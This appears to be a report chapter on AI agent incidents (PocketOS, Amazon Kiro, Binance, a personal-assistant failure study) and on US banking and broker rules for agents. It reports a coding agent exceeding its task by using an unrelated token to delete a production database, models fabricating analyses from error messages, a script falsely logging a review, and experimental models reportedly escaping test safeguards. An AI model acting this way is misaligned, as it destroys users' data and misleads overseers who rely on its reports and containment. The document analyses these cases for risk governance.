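Public reports of agent failures inside companies mostly concern a single agent with more access than its task required. Three cases since December 2025 have been reported in unusual detail: a deleted database at the software company PocketOS, several outages at Amazon, and a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nobody has shown that a team of agents caused any of them, so they are better evidence about permissions than about multi-agent failures. They also show how hard it is to establish the facts when the companies involved hold the records.

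### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database.

The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried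 it out without requiring confirmation. This deleted the production database, which was stored on that volume, in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Both companies accept that the token allowed far more than managing domains, but they disagree about why. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations or environments. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Each side seems partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database.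 But none of the token types Railway listed is limited to one kind of operation, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had disappeared with the volume, because Railway stores a volume's backups inside it. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database, so the permanent loss in the first headlines did not happen, but a weekend was still lost. Railway also changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Previously, they could undo deletions made through its dashboard but not those made by software commands. When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported the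 recovery, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a comparable statement.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of what happened, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation from the material available to it. The command that Railway received is a much better record. The rule that the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it did not literally cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. Crane drew the sounder conclusion that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems the agent can reach have to enforce the limits.

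In *9 seconds*, mhsu2112, a former financial regulator, argues that the weaknesses existed before the agent was involved. A person or an ordinary script with the same token could have deleted the same volume. The agent's deletion was faster, unrelated to anything its operator had asked for, and made through a route with fewer safeguards than the dashboard. PocketOS thought the agent was confined to testing, but it could reach the live system. A bank should therefore classify an agent by what its credentials allow, regardless of its intended role. The technical findings come from a prototype accident report that AI models wrote from public sources, so the post offers a useful interpretation but no new facts.

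The incident involved only one agent, which acted outside its assigned task, a form of role confusion that can occur without other agents. A second agent reviewing code changes might not have prevented the deletion, because the command went directly to Railway and was not a code change.

### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage. The Financial Times, citing several anonymous employees, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it encountered a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied in February that the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one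 of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

A second dispute followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. In the longest, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Roytburg's account of Amazon's internal documents comes from the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon published another rebuttal.

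| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December outage? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error, in the form of a misconfigured role |
| Did AI tools cause a second AWS outage? | Yes | No |
| How much did AI contribute to the March outages? | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, until someone deleted the reference | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
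| Did Amazon tighten its checks in March? | An executive told staff to expect "controlled friction" on changes to the most critical systems | It added no approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |

The two explanations of the December outage conflict less than they appear to. Amazon objects to blaming AI, but does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Briefly only summarises other outlets' stories, so this detail needs better support. If it is correct, a person's mistake allowed the agent to take the harmful step. A trace would identify the agent's step, and the permission records would identify the person's mistake.

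Amazon also argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool. Any tool could have been given the same permission, but an ordinary one deletes an environment only when someone tells it to, and the employees say Kiro decided to do so itself. Anyone who gives an agent its operator's permissions is assuming that it will hesitate where an experienced engineer would. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

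The March incident that involved AI began when an AI tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki page and an engineer followed it. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. That explains the size of the outage, but not the tool's part in the original error.

This is error propagation in which the next step in the chain is a person. Checking the advice against the wiki would not have helped, just as re-reading the payslip did not help in the loan example. The engineer needed to check it against another source, such as the live system's current settings.

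It is unclear whether the tool was an agent, meaning software that takes actions. Roytburg quotes Amazon as attributing the advice to "an agent", but the version on Amazon's website reads "an AI tool". Neither version mentions more than one agent or tool.

Outsiders cannot settle most of these disputes, because Amazon's statements include no logs and the reports rely on anonymous staff and leaked documents. Each side also has a stake in its own account, since Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and the Financial Times, according to Amazon, had to correct part of its March story. Later commentary often leaves out this uncertainty. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, treats extra reviews by senior engineers as an established fact and bases part of its advice on them, although Amazon denies introducing such a requirement.

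### Two cryptocurrency thefts

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. According to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), US authorities blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea has denied the accusation.

Constantin (2026) summarises Binance's findings in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The attackers had spent about five months using deception and malicious software to get into employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to move the money.

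Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, its first explanation of how the attackers got in, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention the AI tool. Four days later, a longer report by Binance (2026) listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. The exchange is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them, and has promised an independent review.

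The public accounts do not establish what the tool was for, what permissions it had, whether it acted as an agent or whether it was connected to other agents. If it could reach computers that the attackers could not, it may have been a confused deputy, like the specialist agents in Microsoft's tests that gave restricted data to an assistant. It could also have been little more than a convenient way to send a file.

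Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. The other steps used established methods, including exploiting an overly broad deployment permission. Segal was commenting from outside, but his account fits what Binance has published. The theft shows that companies have to plan for intruders giving instructions to their agents. It is poor evidence that agents make costly mistakes, since the tool may have done exactly what its user asked. Binance said it would absorb the whole loss, so accountability to customers was simpler than the technical cause.

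In another theft, attackers stole more than $100 million in bitcoin after AI tools missed a serious flaw in the software inside Coldcard bitcoin wallets, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The Canadian company Coinkite, which makes the wallets, had used the tools to review the software. The flaw lay in how software components interacted, so a review of each component separately could easily have missed it. The OECD's account, a short AI-generated summary, does not establish how many tools Coinkite used or whether people also reviewed the code. A human reviewer might have missed the flaw too.

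### Silent failures in one working system

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied failures that nobody noticed at first in a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026. The assistant runs on one Mac and uses models from eight providers. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, write summaries and send them to the user through messaging apps. Wu designed and operated the system with Claude's help.

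The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each one, something was failing while every automated indicator looked healthy. Wu sorted them by how the error went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks: correct code behaves differently on the production machine | 1 | A malformed character stopped a monitoring script, which stayed down for seven days |
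| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's used-up quota reached the operator as "Bad Gateway", with the cause stripped out |
| Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Missed operational steps and blind spots | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

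The first class is larger than its count suggests, because Wu also found six smaller problems of that kind.

The news analysis came from a nightly job that looked for themes in about 290 notes. The job first asked a model to pick out what mattered in the notes, stored the results, and then asked a model to find connections between them. One night, a malformed character in web text cut a request short, and the receiving software returned an error. The script wrote its error messages to the same output as its results, so "HTTP Error 400" was stored in place of the themes. The model at the second step, instructed to find connections, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models). The system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest.

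Wu calls this failing plausibly. An ordinary program that receives an error message instead of data will often crash or print something odd, which would alert the user, but a language model can turn the same message into fluent text. The most important fix was one small change to the script, which sent error messages to a separate output.

The jobs pass text to one another through stored files and the chat history, although they are not a team with assigned roles, so the study is better evidence about handoffs than the incidents at PocketOS, Amazon and Binance. The error also arose by itself, unlike those Singh and Pawar planted. The same thing could happen to the lender if the credit bureau's error page ended up in the credit history field and the pricing agent described the applicant's record from it. A simple format check could catch this mistake, unlike the misleading payslip, because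 an error page does not look like a credit record.

In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change the computer's security settings. Wu also classed one failure as fabrication even though no model wrote the false content. When a weekly review job could not reach its model, a backup script sent leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had run. This failure is a particular concern for regulated firms, because an investigator who trusted the log would conclude that the review had taken place.

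The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed or understood them. The longest was a backup that kept failing because the operating system denied it access to a disk. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty results were recorded as normal. In another case, 67 automated checks had passed for months without running any code, because a program read the wrong field for their instructions. Wu now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it is supposed to find. A lender could do the same by occasionally putting a false payslip through its loan system.

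A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 tests caught almost none, partly because faults that tests catch early never become silent failures and so aren't counted. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. But checks added afterwards were at least half effective against a repeat in 13 of the 15.

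These proportions come from one system with one attentive user, so they will not carry over to a bank. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude also drafted the paper. Failures that no one had noticed by June are missing. The errors seem likely to spread the same way elsewhere, because they spread through ordinary features such as stored results and backup scripts. People in a large firm may be less likely to notice failures. Wu knew the projects and could tell when a digest looked wrong, while a credit officer reads about strangers and may have hundreds of files to read.

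### Databases, vendor lists and missing cases

Two public databases collect incidents like these. The AI Incident Database groups press reports by incident and numbers each incident. The PocketOS incident is number 1469, and its entry has the word "reportedly" in the title. The entry lists three reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that provides an AI-generated summary of each event and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. Each entry carries a notice that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

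Both are useful for identifying that an incident happened, roughly when, and which companies to look into, but they are much less reliable on causes. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) includes AWS among the affected services and attributes the disruption to poor review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies both points, but the summary does not mention the dispute. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss without mentioning that Railway recovered the data.

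Counting entries is also a poor way to measure how often AI fails. The OECD's entry *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) is about AI that successfully blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds. A count of press reports is also likely to rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if systems fail no more often. Neither database can provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble.

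A list from a company that sells AI security or monitoring is even weaker evidence if it repeats incidents without a source. Suppose such a list described a burst of unauthorised trades at a bank but cited no regulator's notice, court filing or statement from the bank. The story could be true, because a bank might not have to announce the loss, but a firm should not use it in a risk assessment without a document to check.

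Courts and regulators produce better evidence because they have to set out the facts they rely on. A Canadian tribunal's ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot and a US Food and Drug Administration warning letter about a drug maker's use of AI are both public. However, these documents exist only when someone brings a claim or an inspector finds a breach.

mhsu2112, the former regulator who wrote about PocketOS, proposes a model based on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents independently and tries to explain them without assigning blame. AI companies would first adopt common reporting practices, and regulators would later expect independent reviews of serious incidents. This would help with the conflicts of interest in the current record. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Railway was defending its product to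 other customers.

Wu cites earlier work by Ezell and colleagues on what agent incident reports should contain, and would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who discovered it. A report on a multi-agent system would also need to list the agents, their permissions, and what they passed to each other at each handoff. Crane published the deletion command and the agent's reply, but not the full trace. Amazon and Binance have released less than Crane did.

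The shortage of public incidents involving several agents is therefore weak evidence that such systems are safe. Fewer companies may run them, and those that do have no general reason to disclose how many agents took part in a failure. A bad handoff is also harder to notice than a deleted database, because the resulting decision can look ordinary. The loan with the December bonus would not reach any incident database unless the borrower defaulted, complained, and got somebody to trace the income figure back to the payslip.

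## United States rules for banks and brokers

Regulators can demand from American banks and brokers the kind of records that Amazon and Binance kept private, but they have published little about what those records should contain when agents did the work. In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators rewrote their main guidance on checking models, but the new version does not cover AI agents. One of them gave its examiners a framework for agents in November, but the framework does not bind banks. Brokers have to fit their use of agents into their existing duties to supervise their business and keep records.

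### What model risk management asks of a bank

Banks use models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. They use model risk management to avoid losses from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Validation tests whether a model's method makes sense and whether its predictions match what happens. Monitoring repeats those tests while the model is in use. Independent challenge, which regulators call "effective challenge", means that people with enough expertise and independence look for the model's faults and have enough influence to make the bank fix them.

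If a credit scorecard predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so 420 defaults would be seven standard deviations too many. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap, but a recession might, because it causes many borrowers to default together. An independent reviewer might ask whether the bank built the scorecard from loans made when unemployment was low. The bank could then adjust the scorecard or stop using it for that group.

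These checks work well because the scorecard is fixed, so it gives the same score for the same data, and the bank can compare that score with the borrower's later repayment record. A team of agents can treat the same application differently on two runs, and repayment records don't show whether an agent summarised a payslip correctly. The team also changes often because the bank edits instructions and vendors update models. If each of four agents had two versions during a quarter, up to 16 combinations could have handled loans, and the bank might have tested only one.

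Validating the agents one at a time would miss failures that arise between them. In Microsoft's compensation workflow, most agents stayed within their own payment limits while the total exceeded the cap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, similarly argues that the 2011 guidance suited individual models, each with a named owner and an independent validator, better than it suits agents working together. A second agent is also a poor substitute for independent challenge, because models often make the same mistakes and an agent has no authority to make a bank withdraw a system.

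A bank can still apply some of the method by running the whole team on past applications and comparing its decisions with what borrowers later did. But a good repayment rate would not prove that every handoff was sound, since the applicant with the December bonus might repay the loan anyway.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and software that only follows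 fixed rules. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The new guidance is looser even for the models it covers. The table is based on *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
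| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and standing to bring about change |
| Independence of validation | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour of the review matters more than who reports to whom |
| Internal audit | A list of specific tasks | A general duty to judge whether practices are rigorous and effective |

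A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

Because the guidance excludes agents, it can cover only part of a single loan process. If an American bank added a statistical scorecard to the loan system from the earlier example, the guidance would cover the scorecard but not the intake agent that supplied the applicant's income. The bank could validate the scorecard thoroughly and still give it an income inflated by a bonus. Validators should therefore check which of the scorecard's inputs came from an agent.

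The agencies expect banks to rely on their broader risk management and governance when they use agents. In a speech on 1 May, Federal Reserve vice chair Michelle Bowman said banks were already using existing frameworks for AI, but asked whether supervisory guidance was fit for the future (Federal Reserve, 2026). She added that the Federal Reserve expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of agents. In practice, a bank's ordinary controls over purchasing, access, records, compliance and audit have to cover agents too.

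This gives banks a choice of methods, but examiners can still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. American Banker warns against relying too heavily on the word "guidance". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the law that lets Congress review new rules. Orrick also reports complaints that that guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for small banks.

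In April, the agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Agencies use such requests to collect evidence from the public, often before they write new guidance. As of 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

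Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a topic in every routine examination. Examiners asked about higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. At that stage, they were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI in banks' everyday business. The OCC's announcement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the government's new name for AI, which comes from a recent presidential order, so the title does not limit the framework to systems more capable than people.

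April's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic (OCC, 2026), so the framework is more relevant to the generative and agentic AI that the April guidance left out. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with less weight given to the agent's technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

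A bank could misapply this principle by rating each agent separately. The intake agent in the loan example only fills in a form, so it would look low-risk, yet its error caused the unaffordable loan. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that a bank may consider, including interdependencies, autonomy, permissions and whether anyone can reverse a decision. An examiner could cite interdependencies to ask the bank to rate the whole loan process.

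The framework has sixteen components. Several of them address problems that the earlier experiments exposed:

| Component | What a bank may do | Use in a team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | Record what an agent may do, what data it may use, and who or what may invoke it | Stops a specialist from answering any agent that asks for restricted data |
| Human oversight | Decide when a person approves an action beforehand and when a person only monitors | Puts a person before the payment, where a mistake becomes costly |
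| Accountability | Name an executive and an owner for each use | Gives someone responsibility for the handoffs as well as the agents |
| Monitoring | Watch for rare, harmful events as well as average performance | Can reveal a serious error that a good average would hide |
| Resilience | Test how to detect, stop and recover from a failure | Keeps loans moving if the bank has to switch off an agent |

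The number of cases also affects whether human oversight works. A credit officer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to read the review agent's summary, but probably not to compare a payslip with a year of bank statements. An examiner would therefore learn little about the quality of the checks from knowing only that a person approved every loan.

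The OCC also allows banks to borrow from model risk management. Morrison Foerster explains that some of its principles may help banks validate and monitor agents, if they adapt those principles to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. OCC examiners may therefore still ask about similar tests, even though the agencies left agents out of the April guidance.

However, the framework sets no new requirements for banks, so an examiner could not cite a bank simply for failing to name an owner or map its handoffs. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

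### What brokers have to supervise and record

A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or for itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees these firms. FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 annual oversight report.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The firm's procedures must require a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review transactions and document the review in writing. A compliance agent can help prepare the review but cannot hold the licence required to conduct it. If a firm uses AI as part of its supervision, FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures cover whether the model is reliable and accurate.

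FINRA also lists seven risks of agents. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Risk on FINRA's list | Example in a team of agents |
|---|---|
| Acting without human approval | The last agent places an order as soon as the others agree |
| Exceeding scope or authority | A research agent sends advice directly to a customer |
| Reasoning that is hard to trace | Nobody can tell which agent dropped an important fact |
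| Misuse of sensitive data | An agent passes on account details that the next agent does not need |
| Lack of specialist knowledge | An agent treats a fund that restricts withdrawals as if it were cash |
| Badly designed rewards | An agent favours products that generate more sales |
| Bias, invented facts and privacy failures | A later agent repeats an invented investment return |

The list has no separate entry for mistakes that pass between agents, although several of the risks it includes can contribute to them. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to involve people, and how to restrict what agents can do. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when. FINRA does not present these suggestions as requirements.

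In January 2026, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, described six kinds of agent that member firms were beginning to explore. These agents talk to customers, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse and money laundering, run business processes, or execute trades. The business-process agents most resemble the teams in the earlier experiments because they coordinate actions across several systems. Ruppert based this list on conversations with firms and did not say how many used each kind. The observations created no new requirements. FINRA publishes its oversight report annually, so firms should check these risks and suggestions against the latest edition.

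SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. Related rules require the firm to record what information it collected from and gave to the customer under that regulation, and who is responsible for the account. The firm must keep these records for at least six years.

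It is less clear whether a message from one agent to another counts as a business communication. A firm that deletes such messages could argue that they were only intermediate steps in a computer program, like the working figures in a spreadsheet. But it may then be unable to show why it made a recommendation.

### Reconstructing one recommendation

Suppose a customer tells her broker in May that she will need $60,000 for a house in 18 months. The account form she completed two years earlier lists her goal as long-term growth. The firm uses four agents. A profile agent summarises the customer's needs, a research agent selects investments, a recommendation agent drafts the advice, and a compliance agent checks it. A human representative then approves the advice and sends it.

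The profile agent relies on the old form and leaves out the call. The other agents recommend putting $60,000 into a property fund that restricts withdrawals for five years. Eighteen months later, the customer cannot get her money out, and she complains. To understand what happened, an examiner would need the following records:

| Part of the process | Record needed | Gap that would defeat the examiner |
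|---|---|---|
| Customer's information | The form and notes of the call, as they stood in May | The firm kept only the current profile, which it has since updated |
| Profile agent | The sources it received and the exact summary it passed on | The log contains the summary but not its sources |
| Research agent | The investments it considered, with their costs and restrictions | The log contains only the fund it chose |
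| Recommendation agent | Its instructions, model version, input and output | The vendor has replaced the model and nobody recorded the old version |
| Compliance agent | The rules it applied and the evidence it could see | The log contains only "pass" |
| Representative | The person's identity, the time of approval, and any changes | Several people shared one login |
| Customer's copy | The advice and disclosures that she received | The firm saved a draft instead |

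Losing the call notes would do the most damage. The surviving records would all look consistent, because a property fund can suit someone who wants long-term growth, and the compliance agent would appear to have checked the advice properly. With both the notes and the profile agent's input, an examiner could establish whether the profile agent ignored the notes, which would point to a fault in the agent, or never received them, which would point to the software or the people who connected the agent to the firm's records.

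The examiner could not fill the gaps by rerunning the agents, because a newer model might behave differently and even the old one might produce another answer. Like the "confession" at PocketOS, an agent's explanation of the recommendation would be new text rather than a record from May.

The records also need a common case number and reliable timestamps, because a broker might keep the call notes in one system, the agents' logs in another and the approval in a third. If each of the seven records in the table is available 98% of the time and gaps occur independently, about 13% of recommendations will lack at least one record. In real systems, gaps often occur together, for example when a logging service fails, so a firm should measure the actual rate by trying to reconstruct a sample of old recommendations. Someone who did not work on the system should do the test, because its developers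 may fill gaps from memory.

Complete records would not make this recommendation lawful. They might prove that the firm knew about the house and still recommended a fund the customer could not sell in time. They might also show that the representative approved 40 recommendations in two minutes, which would make the approval poor evidence of a review.

### How banks limited their agents in autumn 2026

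By October, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no details of the banks' answers.

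Several large and mid-sized banks also tightened their own controls, according to *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. They acted because experimental OpenAI models had escaped testing safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Several banks set up internal teams to examine their systems.

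Sources told Reuters that banks were giving agents fewer credentials, separating them from critical systems, and isolating test environments from everyday operations. Some were managing agents' identities and access through the programs they use for employees. One source said banks were also limiting how long agents could run, blocking their access to passwords and records, and preparing to continue operations if they had to shut an agent down.

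Restricting credentials is probably the most useful of these measures. It could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds and was too fast for a time limit to stop. Time limits are more useful against agents that repeat work or gradually explore systems they do not need. To protect evidence, the bank also has to log an agent's actions where the agent cannot edit the records.

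None of these limits would have stopped the loan based on the December bonus. All four agents had permission to do what they did, they could have finished within minutes, and none entered a forbidden system. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) describes a related danger, in which an agent pursuing its assigned goal takes an unexpected action. Staff may struggle to notice the resulting weakness in real time, and the problem can grow if the agent keeps working. Banks therefore need to check the content of decisions as well as limit access.

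### Who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake

Customers can also use their own agents to pay bills or move money. Reuters reports that US banks had already been blocking outside agents from operating in customer accounts. In November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that major banks were telling customers they might have to bear losses from AI mistakes.

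Regulators have begun to examine whether those terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* and *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, published on 7 and 8 December 2026. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

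Disputes over an agent's payment are likely to involve whether the customer authorised it. Federal rules on electronic transfers generally limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment if the customer reports it promptly. That protection usually does not apply when the customer gave the login to the person who made the payment, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Lawyers could disagree about whether an agent counts as such a person, and about whether a customer who asked an agent to pay a $500 bill authorised the $5,000 payment it made.

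The bank can reasonably argue that it did not choose the customer's agent and cannot inspect it. The customer can reply that the bank is better placed to spot an unusual payment and ask for confirmation. A bank has no such defense when its own agents make a mistake. The borrower in the loan example did not choose the intake agent or decide what it could do, so terms that made the borrower pay for the agent's errors would be much harder to defend.

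### Flexible guidance or explicit rules

One argument for flexible rules is that AI changes quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports regulators' view that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks still have to address the risks. A rule requiring banks to revalidate a system after every model update might work if the vendor updates the model yearly but be unworkable if it does so weekly. The rule might also lead banks to keep an old model with more known faults because replacing it would take too much paperwork.

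Small banks have another reason to prefer guidance, because requirements designed for a trading bank could cost a community bank more than its agents save. InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* reports that Bowman asked for comments on where draft practices from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, might be too rigid. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

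Supporters of explicit rules doubt that existing powers are enough. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

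The main disagreement is about what an examiner can do before anyone loses money. After a bank has made hundreds of unaffordable loans, an examiner can point to the losses and the breaches of lending law. Before that, the examiner may see only that nobody is responsible for the handoff between intake and verification. Without an explicit rule, the bank can reply that its own controls are adequate, and the examiner has to show that the gap is unsafe or unsound. A rule would shorten that argument, but banks might then do only the minimum it requires.

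American Banker accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes. Naming that person and keeping the input, output, version and approval for each important decision both seem good subjects for a rule, because neither depends on the technology. Regulators could require those records and leave banks to choose how they test their agents, since testing methods are most likely to change. The costs would still need to be proportionate, since a drafting assistant does not need the same records as an agent that approves loans.

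### Britain, the euro area and Singapore

Other financial regulators differ in how directly they address agents and in what they ask banks to do. CRA says international approaches to model and AI risk are diverging.

Under the Bank of England's principles for managing model risk, in force since May 2024, covered banks should make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Britain's senior managers regime lets supervisors hold individuals responsible. The principles can cover models with qualitative output, whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates. A British bank therefore could not exclude an agent from the framework merely because it produces text.

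The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring. Anand and colleagues report that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks in October to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors feared that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. Recovery plans would help a bank keep operating after a cyberattack or a shutdown of its agents, but they would not help it notice a plausible loan decision based on the wrong income.

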